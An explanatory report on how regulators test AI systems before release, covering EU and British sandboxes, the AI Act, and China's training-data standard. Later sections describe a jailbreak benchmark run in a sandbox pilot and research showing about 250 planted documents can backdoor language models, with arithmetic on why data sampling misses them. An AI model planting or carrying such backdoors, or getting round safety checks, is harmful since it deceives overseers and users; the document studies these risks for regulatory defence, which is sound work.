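# Pre-market regulatory testing of AI systems whose behaviour depends on training data

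## Why does the system to be tested not exist until training ends?

In pre-market testing, a public authority, or the maker following an authority's rules, examines a product before it goes on sale. Medicines, cars and medical devices go through it in most countries. The examiner measures how the finished product, or a sample of it, behaves and decides whether people may buy it. Many products now contain machine learning, software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. A developer can show the examiner the program, the examples and the plan long before launch, but the part that will read X-rays or rank videos does not exist until a computer has finished training on the examples. In some products, that part keeps changing afterwards.

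### Code, data and weights

In an ordinary program, a person has written every rule. A tax calculator multiplies income by a rate because a line of its code contains that multiplication. With patience, an inspector can read the code and work out what the program will do with any input before anyone runs it.

The code of a learned system is more general than that of an ordinary program. It gives a procedure for adjusting numbers, called weights, until the system's answers fit a set of examples, called the training data. The computation that sets the weights is the training run. Once it ends, the weights largely determine how the system behaves, as written rules do in an ordinary program.

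A spam filter small enough to work out by hand shows how much depends on the data. Suppose it looks for a single word, "invoice", and an engineer trains it on 100 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, assuming that the two kinds are equally common. "Invoice" appears in 30 of the spam messages and 2 of the legitimate ones. The chance that a new message containing the word is spam follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence:

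$$P(\text{spam}\mid\text{invoice})=\frac{0.30\times 0.5}{0.30\times 0.5+0.02\times 0.5}=\frac{30}{32}\approx 94\%$$

Now the engineer runs the same code on a second set of messages, perhaps from an accounting firm, in which the counts are reversed: 2 of 100 spam messages and 30 of 100 legitimate ones. The answer becomes 2/32, or 6%. The filter's only weight, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two counts, is +2.7 after the first training run and −2.7 after the second. An inspector who has the code but not the weight cannot predict whether an invoice will reach the inbox.

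A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment during or after training. Suppose the engineer saves the first filter halfway through training, when "invoice" has appeared in 12 of 50 spam messages and 2 of 50 legitimate ones. The saved copy puts the probability that a message containing "invoice" is spam at 12/14, or 86%. A tester could examine this working copy, but nobody will sell it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Suppose a customer trains the finished filter on 50 spam and 50 legitimate messages of its own, with "invoice" in 5 of the spam messages and 40 of the legitimate ones. The running totals are then 35 and 42, and the probability drops to 35/77, or 45%. If the filter blocks everything above 50%, a message that the tested version blocked now gets through.

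With only one word, an inspector who had the data could do the division. But large neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI products, have billions of weights that depend on one another, and nobody knows a general way to calculate their final values from the data without carrying out the training run. Training also involves chance, for instance in the order in which the computer processes the examples, so two runs of the same plan seldom end with identical weights.

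When a trained model ranks the posts in a social media feed, the code alone does not show how the feed will behave. In January 2026 X, formerly Twitter, published the code for its "For You" recommender system, the software that chooses and ranks the posts each user sees. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the Hamburg media research institute Leibniz-HBI, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann says that earlier versions of the code contained visible preferences, including one for Elon Musk's own posts. The new version ranks posts with a model that predicts how likely a user is to engage with each one. The trade publication PPC Land reported that this model replaces features that engineers had written by hand. X released neither the training data nor the final model. Wiedemann also believes the model has learned to favour angry and right-wing content because such content draws reactions.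 He may well be right, but nobody can confirm this from the published code, because any such tendency would be in the model's weights, which X did not release.

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese developer, licensed the app's recommendation algorithm to a joint venture with mostly American owners. According to an announcement carried by the investor Silver Lake, the venture will "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on US users' data. The venture has also promised to review the source code. In a letter to the venture's president, Senator Edward Markey (2026) doubts that either step will reveal or prevent manipulation of the feed. A government official had said that the code runs to some two billion lines and that, by the technology company Oracle's estimate, reviewing it would take three years. Markey asks whether the retraining will cover the whole core system or only portions, and whether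 the data will include what users do or just their profile details. He is right to ask, because any part that the venture doesn't retrain keeps its old weights.

The US Justice Department (2026) concluded in July that a ban on TikTok on government devices does not extend to the venture. It cited the venture's independence, its American majority ownership and its revision of the algorithm and the cybersecurity programme. The revision of the algorithm is part of how the venture made the feed, but finding out what the revised feed shows people requires a test of the trained system.

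### Frozen, adapted, or continuing to learn

How long the timing problem lasts depends on what happens to the weights after release. The simplest case is a system that its maker trains once and then freezes, such as a program that looks for disease in X-rays. Medical regulators call such a system "locked". Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) give the usual definition in *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), which is that a locked algorithm always returns the same answer for the same input and does not change with use. Makers lock a model to prevent it from developing behaviour that nobody has evaluated. Once training ends, the tester has the same system that customers will get.

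A frozen system can still become less accurate if the data it receives in use differ from the data on which its developer trained or tested it. Engineers call this distribution shift. Suppose spam falls from half of all mail to a tenth in the first spam filter example. Among 1,000 messages there are now 100 spam messages, 30 of them with "invoice", and 900 legitimate ones, 18 of them with "invoice". The true chance that a message with the word is spam has dropped to 30/48, about 63%, but the filter still gives 94%. In a hospital, the shift may come from a new scanner or a different mix of patients. Burgon and colleagues cite several studies in which locked medical models lost accuracy over time.

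One company trains a foundation model on a very large general body of data, and others adapt it to particular uses by fine-tuning or written instructions. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, can therefore regulate the model and the system built on it separately, with a different firm responsible for each. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the developer of a "general-purpose AI model", as the Act calls it, has one set of duties, while a firm that builds a high-risk system on top of it has another. The model's testers cannot know every use others will make of it, and those who test a hiring tool or medical assistant built on it may never see how the model was trained.

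An examiner also cannot tell from the adaptation technique alone how much of an earlier test still applies. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) compares two uses of the same method with a similar small labelled dataset. The developer uses it in one case to repair a medical system that has drifted, and in the other to give the system a specialised new task. The balance of benefit and risk differs between the two, so an examiner has to ask about the purpose of a change as well as the method.

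Many recommender systems keep learning from clicks, viewing time and other live reactions, so the version a tester examined may be replaced within days. The new version also learns from behaviour that the earlier one helped to produce, which creates a feedback loop.

Between the locked model and the constantly learning one lies a compromise that Burgon and colleagues call "adaptive" AI. The developer retrains the model in separate steps, for example after a fall in performance or when enough new data have accumulated, and each step yields a version that somebody can test. Even then a comparison between versions can mislead if the developer has renewed the test data too. Suppose version 0 scores 0.6 on the old test set and version 1 scores 0.8 on the new one. The improvement may come from the model or from easier test cases. Burgon and colleagues separate the two by running the old version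 on the new test set as well:

$$\text{learning}=S(M_1\mid D_1)-S(M_0\mid D_1)$$

Here $S(M\mid D)$ is the score of model $M$ on test set $D$. If version 0 also scores 0.8 on the new set, learning is zero and retraining produced no measurable gain. If version 0 scores 0.6, retraining produced a gain of 0.2. "Potential" is the old version's score on the old set minus its score on the new one, and measures how much harder the new cases are for a model that hasn't been updated. "Retention" is an average of the new version's scores on earlier test sets, weighted towards recent sets.

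To test the measures, Burgon and colleagues trained X-ray classifiers and gradually shifted the patient population from one group to another over four updates. A model that could adjust all its weights kept its performance roughly steady. When only the network's final layer could change, performance declined with each update. Retention held, so the model had forgotten little but was failing to learn the new population. A tester could not have distinguished these two problems from the overall score alone. The shifts were simulated and each test set had 300 patients, so the results show that the measures can separate causes of decline but provide little evidence of how often devices in hospitals decline.

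### Why product law expects a fixed article

Regulators can learn about one catheter by testing another because the factory makes both to the same design. Most product law assumes this kind of sameness, including US regulation of medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices so far have fallen into the middle class, where the maker typically has to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed device in intended use, technological characteristics and test performance. High-risk devices need full premarket approval with clinical evidence. The maker generally has to file again if it later changes a device in a way that calls for review.

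The two spam filters are an awkward case for such a comparison because they have the same intended use and code but give opposite answers. Only performance testing would distinguish them, and only if the test messages resembled the customer's real mail.

The FDA has nonetheless authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, the first in 1995. Freezing the models after training helped make this possible. When the total was about 950, Fierce Biotech's *How will regulators adapt to adaptive AI?* reported that the agency had yet to approve a product that could update itself. US law now also lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how they will be tested.

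Nannini and colleagues find a similar assumption in the EU's AI Act. Both of its routes to market for high-risk systems, the maker's own internal check and assessment by an outside body, assume a system whose behaviour an assessor can measure at a given moment. In medicine, *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) identifies the same mismatch in both the United States and Europe between approval meant for a "frozen artifact" and software that alters itself after release. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) goes further and rejects one-time certification altogether, because an audit before release captures a single moment in the life of a system that changes along with its surroundings. That argument is hard to dispute for a recommender, but it is too sweeping for an X-ray reader with frozen weights. The weights in use years later are still the ones the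 assessor tested, so it is the hospital around them that needs monitoring.

Authorities and developers have several procedures for examining AI before release, but only the regulatory sandbox is designed to begin before the model's weights are final. A sandbox is a supervised scheme in which a firm develops or tests a product with a regulator for a limited time; the EU AI Act requires member states to provide for them. Conformity assessment is the EU procedure that checks a high-risk system against legal requirements before sale. Type approval, used in the car industry, is an authority's certificate that a vehicle or component design meets the rules, after which the maker can sell any number of copies. A pre-release test is an evaluation of a trained foundation model, by its developer or an outside body, before general release. Such tests are often voluntary, so the developer largely decides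 what outside testers see and for how long.

### What an examiner can look at, stage by stage

Before training ends, an examiner can inspect only stand-ins for the system that people will use. After training, the examiner can test the system itself, and the open questions are about the setting it is used in and its later versions.

| Stage | What an examiner can look at | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
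| Data | Where the examples come from, whom they cover, how many carry wrong labels | Which patterns the training run will turn into weights, and how strongly |
| Training plan | The code, the goal that the run will optimise, the planned size of the model, the tests to which the developer commits | Whether the run will follow the plan, and what behaviour will come out |
| Small models | The behaviour of cheap models that the developer trains with the same code on similar data | Whether a much larger model will behave the same way |
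| Checkpoints | The behaviour of saved copies, and the trend from one copy to the next | What the rest of the run and any fine-tuning will change |
| Finished model | The exact weights, on whatever tests the examiner chooses | Behaviour on inputs outside the tests, under distribution shift, or after others adapt the model |
| Limited live trial | The system's effect on real people in real conditions, for a short time | Rare or slow harms, and effects on people outside the trial |
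| Later updates | Each new version against the old one on the same test data; the plan for retraining | What happens between checks, and what future users' data will contain |

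## What can a regulatory sandbox examine during development?

Under EU law, a company can usually train a model without showing it to any AI regulator. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on sale or into use, so a firm training a hiring tool, for example, doesn't yet have to meet the Act's requirements. The exclusion does not cover trials on real people, and developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Other laws, especially data protection law, still apply. A firm that wants the regulator involved during development can apply to join a regulatory sandbox.

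In July 2026, the EU amended the Act's rules on sandboxes through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the wording now in force in a marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### From the sandbox plan to the exit report

Two of the Act's provisions can involve a regulator while a model is still in training. Article 57 sets up the sandboxes and explicitly covers training, and Article 59 lets firms train on certain personal data inside them. Article 58 deals with administration. Under Article 60, firms can run trials with real people at any time before release, but in practice a trial needs a model that already works.

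Under the Act, a firm can use a sandbox to "develop, train, validate and test" a system. The Act defines validation data as data for evaluating a trained version and adjusting the learning process, and testing data as data for an independent check before release. An authority that joins during development or training can still influence the weights.

Suppose a company wants to train a model that listens to emergency calls and ranks them by urgency, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. The company applies to the national authority for admission to its sandbox. Article 58 leaves the details of admission to the European Commission. Under the Commission's rules, applicants must get an answer within three months, and small firms must be able to take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. The Commission published a draft of these rules in December 2025, and the EU's data protection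 supervisor, the EDPS (2026), commented on it in March.

Once admitted, the company agrees a sandbox plan with the authority, covering objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods. The plan might commit the company to keep a thousand recorded calls out of training, save a checkpoint every week and show the authority how each checkpoint ranks the cardiac arrests among those calls. The Act doesn't require that much, so how closely an authority follows a training run depends on what it negotiates and whether its staff can interpret the results.

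While the plan runs, the authority gives guidance on the law and supervises the work. If a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights emerges, the company has to reduce it adequately. If no effective remedy exists, the authority can suspend the testing or the company's participation. This power is limited because a company that leaves the sandbox can continue training under Article 2(8), although the finished system will still have to pass conformity assessment before sale.

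Companies have a reason to stay in the sandbox, because they face no fines for breaching the Act as long as they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. They remain liable for any damage to other people. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, the results and the lessons. The public can read the report only if the company and the authority both agree to publish it.

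For the emergency-call company, Article 59 may matter more than the tests. The ambulance service recorded its calls in order to send help, and EU data protection law restricts the reuse of personal data for a different purpose. Article 59 permits such reuse inside a sandbox to develop, train and test systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as health, public safety, transport and energy. The conditions are strict:

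- Anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- The company keeps the recordings in an isolated environment that only authorised people can enter.
- The processing leads to no decision that affects the people on the recordings.
- The company deletes the recordings when its participation ends or their retention period runs out.
- It keeps a complete description of how and why it trained, validated and tested the system, together with the test results.

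The deletion rule protects callers, but it also prevents a later examiner from repeating the training run or checking whether the calls included enough people with a strong regional accent. The examiner can still read how the company trained the model. An authority that wants to check the data has to do it while the sandbox is open.

The Act calls a temporary trial of an unreleased high-risk system on real people "real-world testing", and Article 60 governs such trials when they take place outside a sandbox. The company submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. Where national law allows tacit approval, the plan is approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The trial may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Participants must give informed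 consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data. Authorities can inspect the trial unannounced. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

These conditions suit a tool that sorts job applications, because a recruiter can go back to a CV that the tool rejected. They don't suit the emergency-call model. Nobody can sensibly seek informed consent from a caller whose father has collapsed, and the only exception to consent is for law enforcement. The delay of an ambulance also cannot be undone. The company could run the model silently beside human dispatchers who never see its rankings, which would keep its errors from affecting patients but would not show whether dispatchers come to trust the model too much. A sandbox allows more flexibility, because Article 58 lets the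 authority and the company agree the safeguards for a live trial case by case.

The Omnibus extended Article 60 to more kinds of product and added Article 60a, under which member states may allow live trials of AI in products with their own EU approval regimes, such as cars and aircraft. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the wider rules apply from 2 August 2026. Article 60a keeps most of Article 60's conditions, including consent and the time limit, but omits reversibility. The omission makes sense for a car, since no one can undo an emergency stop, but people in and around the vehicle must then depend on the other safeguards.

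### How many sandboxes are open

The Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The EU published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Member states may share a sandbox or join an existing one.

The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, to open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, including those that a firm builds on its own general-purpose model. If the office uses this power, its sandbox would be the most likely place for a regulator to watch a firm train a general-purpose model and turn it into a product.

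When negotiators agreed the delay in May 2026, only one of the 27 member states had a sandbox in operation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that this sandbox, in Spain, opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems and that the Spanish authority used the experience to write guidelines on complying with the Act. In August 2025, five more countries were setting up sandboxes and 16 had not announced any plans, according to a count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern that Marcelin cites.

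Other counts include Denmark. In May 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) described the Danish sandbox as operational. The counts probably differ because they define an AI sandbox differently. *Unlocking Innovation* describes the Danish scheme as one that concentrates on data protection and does not yet cover the AI Act. On the strict definition, the EU had one working AI sandbox in the spring of 2026, or two if the Danish one qualifies.

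Member states have agreed common principles for all kinds of sandboxes, The Brussels Times reported on 4 December in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Under these principles, countries should set clear entry conditions, have procedures for stopping experiments that could cause harm, and study the results. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the original proposal as a step towards a shared European culture of innovation. The principles are not binding, so countries without a sandbox can ignore them until the AI Act's deadline arrives.

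### The EUSAIR pilot

The best-documented technical test in a European AI sandbox took place in a pilot organised by EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that helps countries prepare their sandboxes. EUSAIR scheduled its pilots for October 2025 to April 2026 and says developers could use them to test real products against the AI Act. The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology joined this pilot as an outside tester, and its researchers describe the work in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026).

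The product was an assistant from an Italian start-up. It asks an organisation questions in English, French or Italian and uses the answers to draft a data protection impact assessment, the analysis that EU privacy law requires before a risky use of personal data. A language model generates the conversation. The EUSAIR consortium supervised the pilot in place of a national authority, using its own legal experts. The start-up sent a product manager and a developer.

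The testers used StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of prompts designed to get past a language model's safety rules. They also built their own test to measure the quality of the impact assessments produced with different language models and in different languages.

A "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks in the StrongREJECT benchmark succeeded. The start-up then added guardrails, which are extra safety checks around a model, and the assistant resisted more of the attacks when the testers ran the benchmark again. The legal experts assessed the remaining risk, and EUSAIR attached the test report to its official exit report.

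The sandbox led to a repair before release, which is what its supporters hope for. Readers cannot tell how big the repair was, because Buscemi and colleagues publish no success rates for the attacks from either run. A second run of the same benchmark is also weak evidence about other attacks, since developers who know which prompts got through can block just those prompts.

The pilot also tried out the Luxembourg institute's testing software, but much of the software went unused. The testers used it to store results, display them to the different parties and produce the report. They ran both tests outside it and imported the scores. The pilot therefore did not exercise the part that runs tests, the questionnaire that classifies a product, or the tamper-evident log meant to prove that nobody altered the results. Buscemi and colleagues also mention no inspection of training data, examination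 of checkpoints or trial with members of the public.

Buscemi and colleagues do not say who trained the language model, which affects what the sandbox could have examined. It was probably another company. One of the tests compared several language models on the same job, which suggests that the start-up could swap one for another, and the start-up responded to the weakness with guardrails instead of retraining. If so, training had finished before the pilot began, and the company that did it had no part in the sandbox plan. The authority could have examined the start-up's instructions to the model, its guardrails and any fine-tuning it did, but the start-up would have had no records of the original training to provide. If the start-up did train the model itself, Article 57 would allow an authority to follow such work, but this pilot began with an assistant that could already hold a conversation.

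A sandbox has more to examine when the applicant trains its own model, as makers of diagnostic or fraud-detection systems often do. The Luxembourg institute's catalogue contains ten tests, including ones for bias, jailbreak resistance, classification accuracy and data drift. Nearly all of them need a model that gives answers, but it need not be the final one. The institute designed the software for repeated assessments during development, so a tester could put the same questions to successive checkpoints and warn the developer in time to change the training plan.

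### Two British schemes

The AI Act does not apply in Britain, where two regulators run their own sandboxes. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms, calls its scheme AI Live Testing. The FCA received 67 responses to its consultation on the idea, according to its *FS25/5*, and closed applications for the first group in September 2025. That group included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander, the lender Gain Credit, the insurer Homeprotect, the pensions company Scottish Widows and a firm called Snorkl. *FCA to assess good and bad use of AI* (Tuahene, 2026) lists eight members of the second group: Barclays, UBS, Experian, GoCardless, Coadjute, Palindrom, Aereve and Scottish Widows again. Advai, which specialises in automated checks on AI, does the technical work with them.

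Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* describes the firms trying out AI for tasks such as debt advice, investment guidance, payments that software agents make for customers, and money-laundering detection. These tests come late in development. A bank that puts an assistant in front of customers already has a trained model, often another company's, and the useful evidence is about how customers and staff respond to it. The second group began in April 2026 and should finish by the end of the year. The FCA (2026) has promised a report on good and poor practice for late 2026, but its evaluation of the scheme is not due until the first quarter of 2027.

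The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) started earlier with medical devices. Its AI Airlock ran a pilot from April 2024 to March 2025, and the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes four case studies. A second phase followed with seven technologies, including software that writes clinical notes, tools for diagnosing cancer and eye disease, and a system that supports obesity treatment. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) lists Tortus, Numan, Panakeia and Octopath among the participants.

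The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) describes the Airlock's purpose as finding out how AI devices fare under current rules and where those rules may need to change. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page, the second phase examined applications that evolve, the regulation of AI diagnostics, and surveillance after release. Part of the work concerned plans for future changes to a device. The pilot had already highlighted the need to monitor products on the market for changes in performance and for users who rely on them too heavily, as Digital Health reported in *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox*.

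That finding is useful, but it also points to a limit of testing products before release. A few months with a handful of hospitals or clinicians can show that over-reliance is possible, but the habit may take longer to form than a sandbox lasts. The published evidence also needs careful reading, because the firms wrote the detailed case studies that accompany the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, though the report also draws on an independent evaluation. The MHRA has since opened a third phase to academics and other developers as well as device makers.

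### Criticisms of sandboxes

There is much truth in the common complaint that sandboxes provide more legal advice than testing. Article 57 requires authorities to give guidance on the Act but does not require them to run their own tests. EUSAIR distinguishes sandboxes that focus on legal and procedural oversight from "digital sandboxes", which add structured technical testing. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) simulated a sandbox with two medical AI products. Its *AI regulatory sandboxes* reports that the results included a document explaining the high-risk requirements for such devices. The document is useful to manufacturers, but it contains no measurements of how either product behaves.

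Advice is still useful early in development. Before training, a warning that the emergency-call recordings leave out a whole region is easy to act on. After training, acting on it may require a new training run. Marcelin cites work by Claudio Novelli and colleagues, who argue that systems at an early stage need different support from systems near release and that sandboxes should offer separate tracks. The complaint is much stronger for a finished product. The EUSAIR lawyers could have discussed the Act's robustness requirement with the start-up at length without discovering that the attacks worked.

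Companies complain that a successful sandbox stay earns them no presumption of conformity. Under this presumption, which EU product law gives to products that follow certain official standards, authorities treat a product as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. Assessors and market surveillance authorities only have to take a sandbox exit report "positively into account" and speed up their procedures "to a reasonable extent". That may seem a poor return to a small firm that has spent months on a sandbox plan. Marcelin cites a World Bank warning, based on financial sandboxes, that administrative burdens and a lack of resources can outweigh the benefits.

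The EU is nonetheless right to withhold the presumption. Suppose the exit report on the emergency-call model records that a checkpoint put 92 of 100 cardiac arrests in the most urgent category. If the company then trains the model for another month, or fine-tunes it for a second city, that result applies to weights that no ambulance service will use. With a presumption, the old result would still count for the new model. A sensible compromise would be for exit reports to identify the exact checkpoint behind each result. An assessor could then reuse the results if the model was unchanged and repeat the tests if it had changed.

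Sandboxes also attract an unrepresentative set of firms, because participation is voluntary and a company that expects to do badly can stay away. This affects how to read the figures that supporters quote from the FCA's older sandbox for financial technology, which opened in 2016. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that successfully completed its tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and authorisation took 40% less time. Neither figure measures whether the products were safer. The FCA also chose which applicants to admit, and the comparison leaves out those that failed, so the stronger companies it covers would probably have raised more money anyway.

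The EU rules address part of this criticism. Sandboxes must be open to any applicant that meets transparent and fair criteria, and small firms have priority. A regulator can learn that a rule is unclear from one confused company, but it needs a representative sample to estimate how often AI products fail, and neither the 12 systems in Spain nor the seven in the Airlock's second phase can provide one. Marcelin also worries that firms may pick the country with the most lenient sandbox. Article 58 increases this incentive, since participation in any national sandbox is supposed to have the same legal effect throughout the EU.

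The most serious criticism of relying on sandbox tests is that companies may help choose them. In the Luxembourg institute's procedure, the tester selects the tests in consultation with the company. Buscemi and colleagues call this a conflict of interest, because a company can make an assessment look favourable by leaving tests out, without misreporting anything. In the EUSAIR pilot, for example, the catalogue offered a test for bias that the parties did not use. They may have had a good reason, but a reader who sees only the improved resistance to attacks would not know that the question of bias was still open.

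Buscemi and colleagues describe two safeguards. Their software records which tests were selected and prints the list in the report, so an authority can see which are missing. The authority can also require a minimum set of tests. The record helps only if someone at the authority knows the product well enough to notice a gap, and the pilot did not test the tamper-evident log. A compulsory minimum is the better safeguard. For the emergency-call model, it could include separate results for each language and region, on calls the company has never held.

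## Can regulators test the training data instead of the system?

European sandboxes are voluntary for companies, but in China a company that wants to offer the public a chatbot or an image generator must check its training data and report the results to the authorities before launch. These checks can start before training, but they give limited insight into what the model will do, because a model can learn behaviour that nobody would find by reading its data.

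### China's standard for training data

The detailed rules are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, better known as GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and mainly covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but it supports the filing that such services need, so companies have good reason to follow it.

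Before collecting anything, the company takes a random sample from each source it is considering, which may be a web domain, a supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. After collection it samples again, and it may train on the material only if the content is within the same limit. The standard lists 29 kinds of illegal and unhealthy content, including incitement to subvert the state, pornography, age discrimination, leaked trade secrets and invasions of privacy.

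The company then has to filter all its data and record where it came from. It needs licences for open datasets, contracts for purchased data, collection records for scraped pages and authorisation from users whose inputs it trains on. It generally needs people's consent to use their personal information. It must have several sources for each language and each type of data, and if it uses foreign data, it has to combine that data "reasonably" with domestic data. A companion standard on pre-training and fine-tuning data took effect on the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert, and requires developers to raise alerts and act when they detect risks.

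An appendix explains how an assessor can verify compliance. Its sample sizes and pass marks are "for reference", but the binding text also includes the 90% pass mark for the model's answers.

| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
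| The model's answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions judged by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The 4,000 items and the 96% come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an earlier document by TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. There, they were requirements for the training data as a whole.

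The company builds the banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions and covers 31 kinds of risk. These are the 29 that apply to data and two more for sensitive services such as medical information, where seriously wrong or useless answers also count as failures. To test refusals, the company needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history, national heroes, gender, age and health. Without them, a company could pass by making its model refuse anything sensitive. The 90% mark applies to the model's answers before any filter in the finished service removes the bad ones.

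Three of the five checks in the table need a trained model, so China doesn't rely on data alone. "Acceptable" also has a political meaning here, because the first group of risks is content that violates "socialist core values". A high score therefore partly measures agreement with the state.

The assessment supports the filing that China's interim measures on generative AI require before the release of services that can sway public opinion. Under TC260's 2024 document, a provider assessed itself against every provision or hired an outside assessor, then submitted the report with its filing. An in-house report needed signatures from the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legality. The 2025 standard describes its role more briefly, as support for filing, testing and evaluation.

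It is hard to say how strictly the authorities enforce the standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated it in May 2026, writes in its introduction that it is unclear whether the stricter measures can be enforced, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China. The standard itself gives some grounds for doubt, because much of its appendix has the assessor read records that the company wrote. It also requires a company to reassess its model after an "important" update but does not define the term.

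### The European rules

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, but the Act sets no pass marks for data. The article will bind the makers of these systems once that part of the Act applies. They will have to document where the data came from and how they cleaned and labelled them, look for biases that could harm people, and identify gaps. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

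If the recordings used to train the emergency-call model in the sandbox example left out a whole region, they would still pass the Chinese sampling test, because they would contain nothing illegal. The gap would be a fault under Article 10, because the system will serve callers from that region. But Article 10 doesn't specify how many calls from the region are enough, so somebody has to decide, and two assessors could reasonably disagree.

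A foundation model has no single purpose against which to judge its data, so the Act instead requires the developer to publish a summary of the training content, using a European Commission template. The template covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, meaning data that another model generated. For scraped websites, large developers list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. A newspaper can use the list to find out whether a developer scraped its site. The summary is a weak safety check because no one samples the data and a list of domains doesn't show what the documents contain.

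### What a sample of 4,000 documents can find

A random sample is good at finding common faults. Suppose 5% of a company's text is unacceptable. A random sample of 4,000 documents would contain about 200 bad ones, with a standard deviation of 14. The 96% pass mark allows only 160, so the dataset would pass about 0.2% of the time, whether it holds a million or a billion documents. If each document takes a minute to read, the check takes 67 hours.

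Against rare faults the same sample is nearly useless. Suppose someone has planted 250 documents among a billion. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 contains at least one of them is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{250}{10^9}\right)^{4000}\approx\frac{4000\times 250}{10^9}=0.001$$

or 0.1%. For a 95% chance of drawing even one, people would have to read about 12 million documents.

The software check covers at least a tenth of the data, so in this example it would process about 25 of the planted documents. But the software searches for keywords and for the listed risks, and a planted document may contain neither. Even if the software flagged all 25, the dataset would still pass, because the pass mark is 98% and 25 documents in a hundred million barely change the share that passes.

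The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data that were meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a certain phrase appears in the prompt. They chose a harmless backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish.

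With 100 planted documents, the backdoor did not work. With 250, it worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted text made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to attack.

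The number of planted documents needed may be different for the leading commercial models, which are much larger than 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a second kind of backdoor. But even if an attacker had to plant thousands of documents, a data inspector could not reliably find them with a sample of 4,000.

GB/T 45654-2025 requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find. However, its appendix only requires the assessor to confirm that the company has a technical method and records of its use, and it doesn't specify the method. Ordinary test questions will miss a backdoor unless one of them contains the phrase that triggers it.

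### Subliminal learning

A planted document at least differs from the documents around it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case in which every item in a dataset looks innocent and the model still acquires an unwanted trait from it. They called this subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) breaks the experiment into four steps:

1. Researchers give a language model, the "teacher", some trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
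2. They collect its answers to prompts that have nothing to do with cats, such as requests to continue a list of three-digit numbers.
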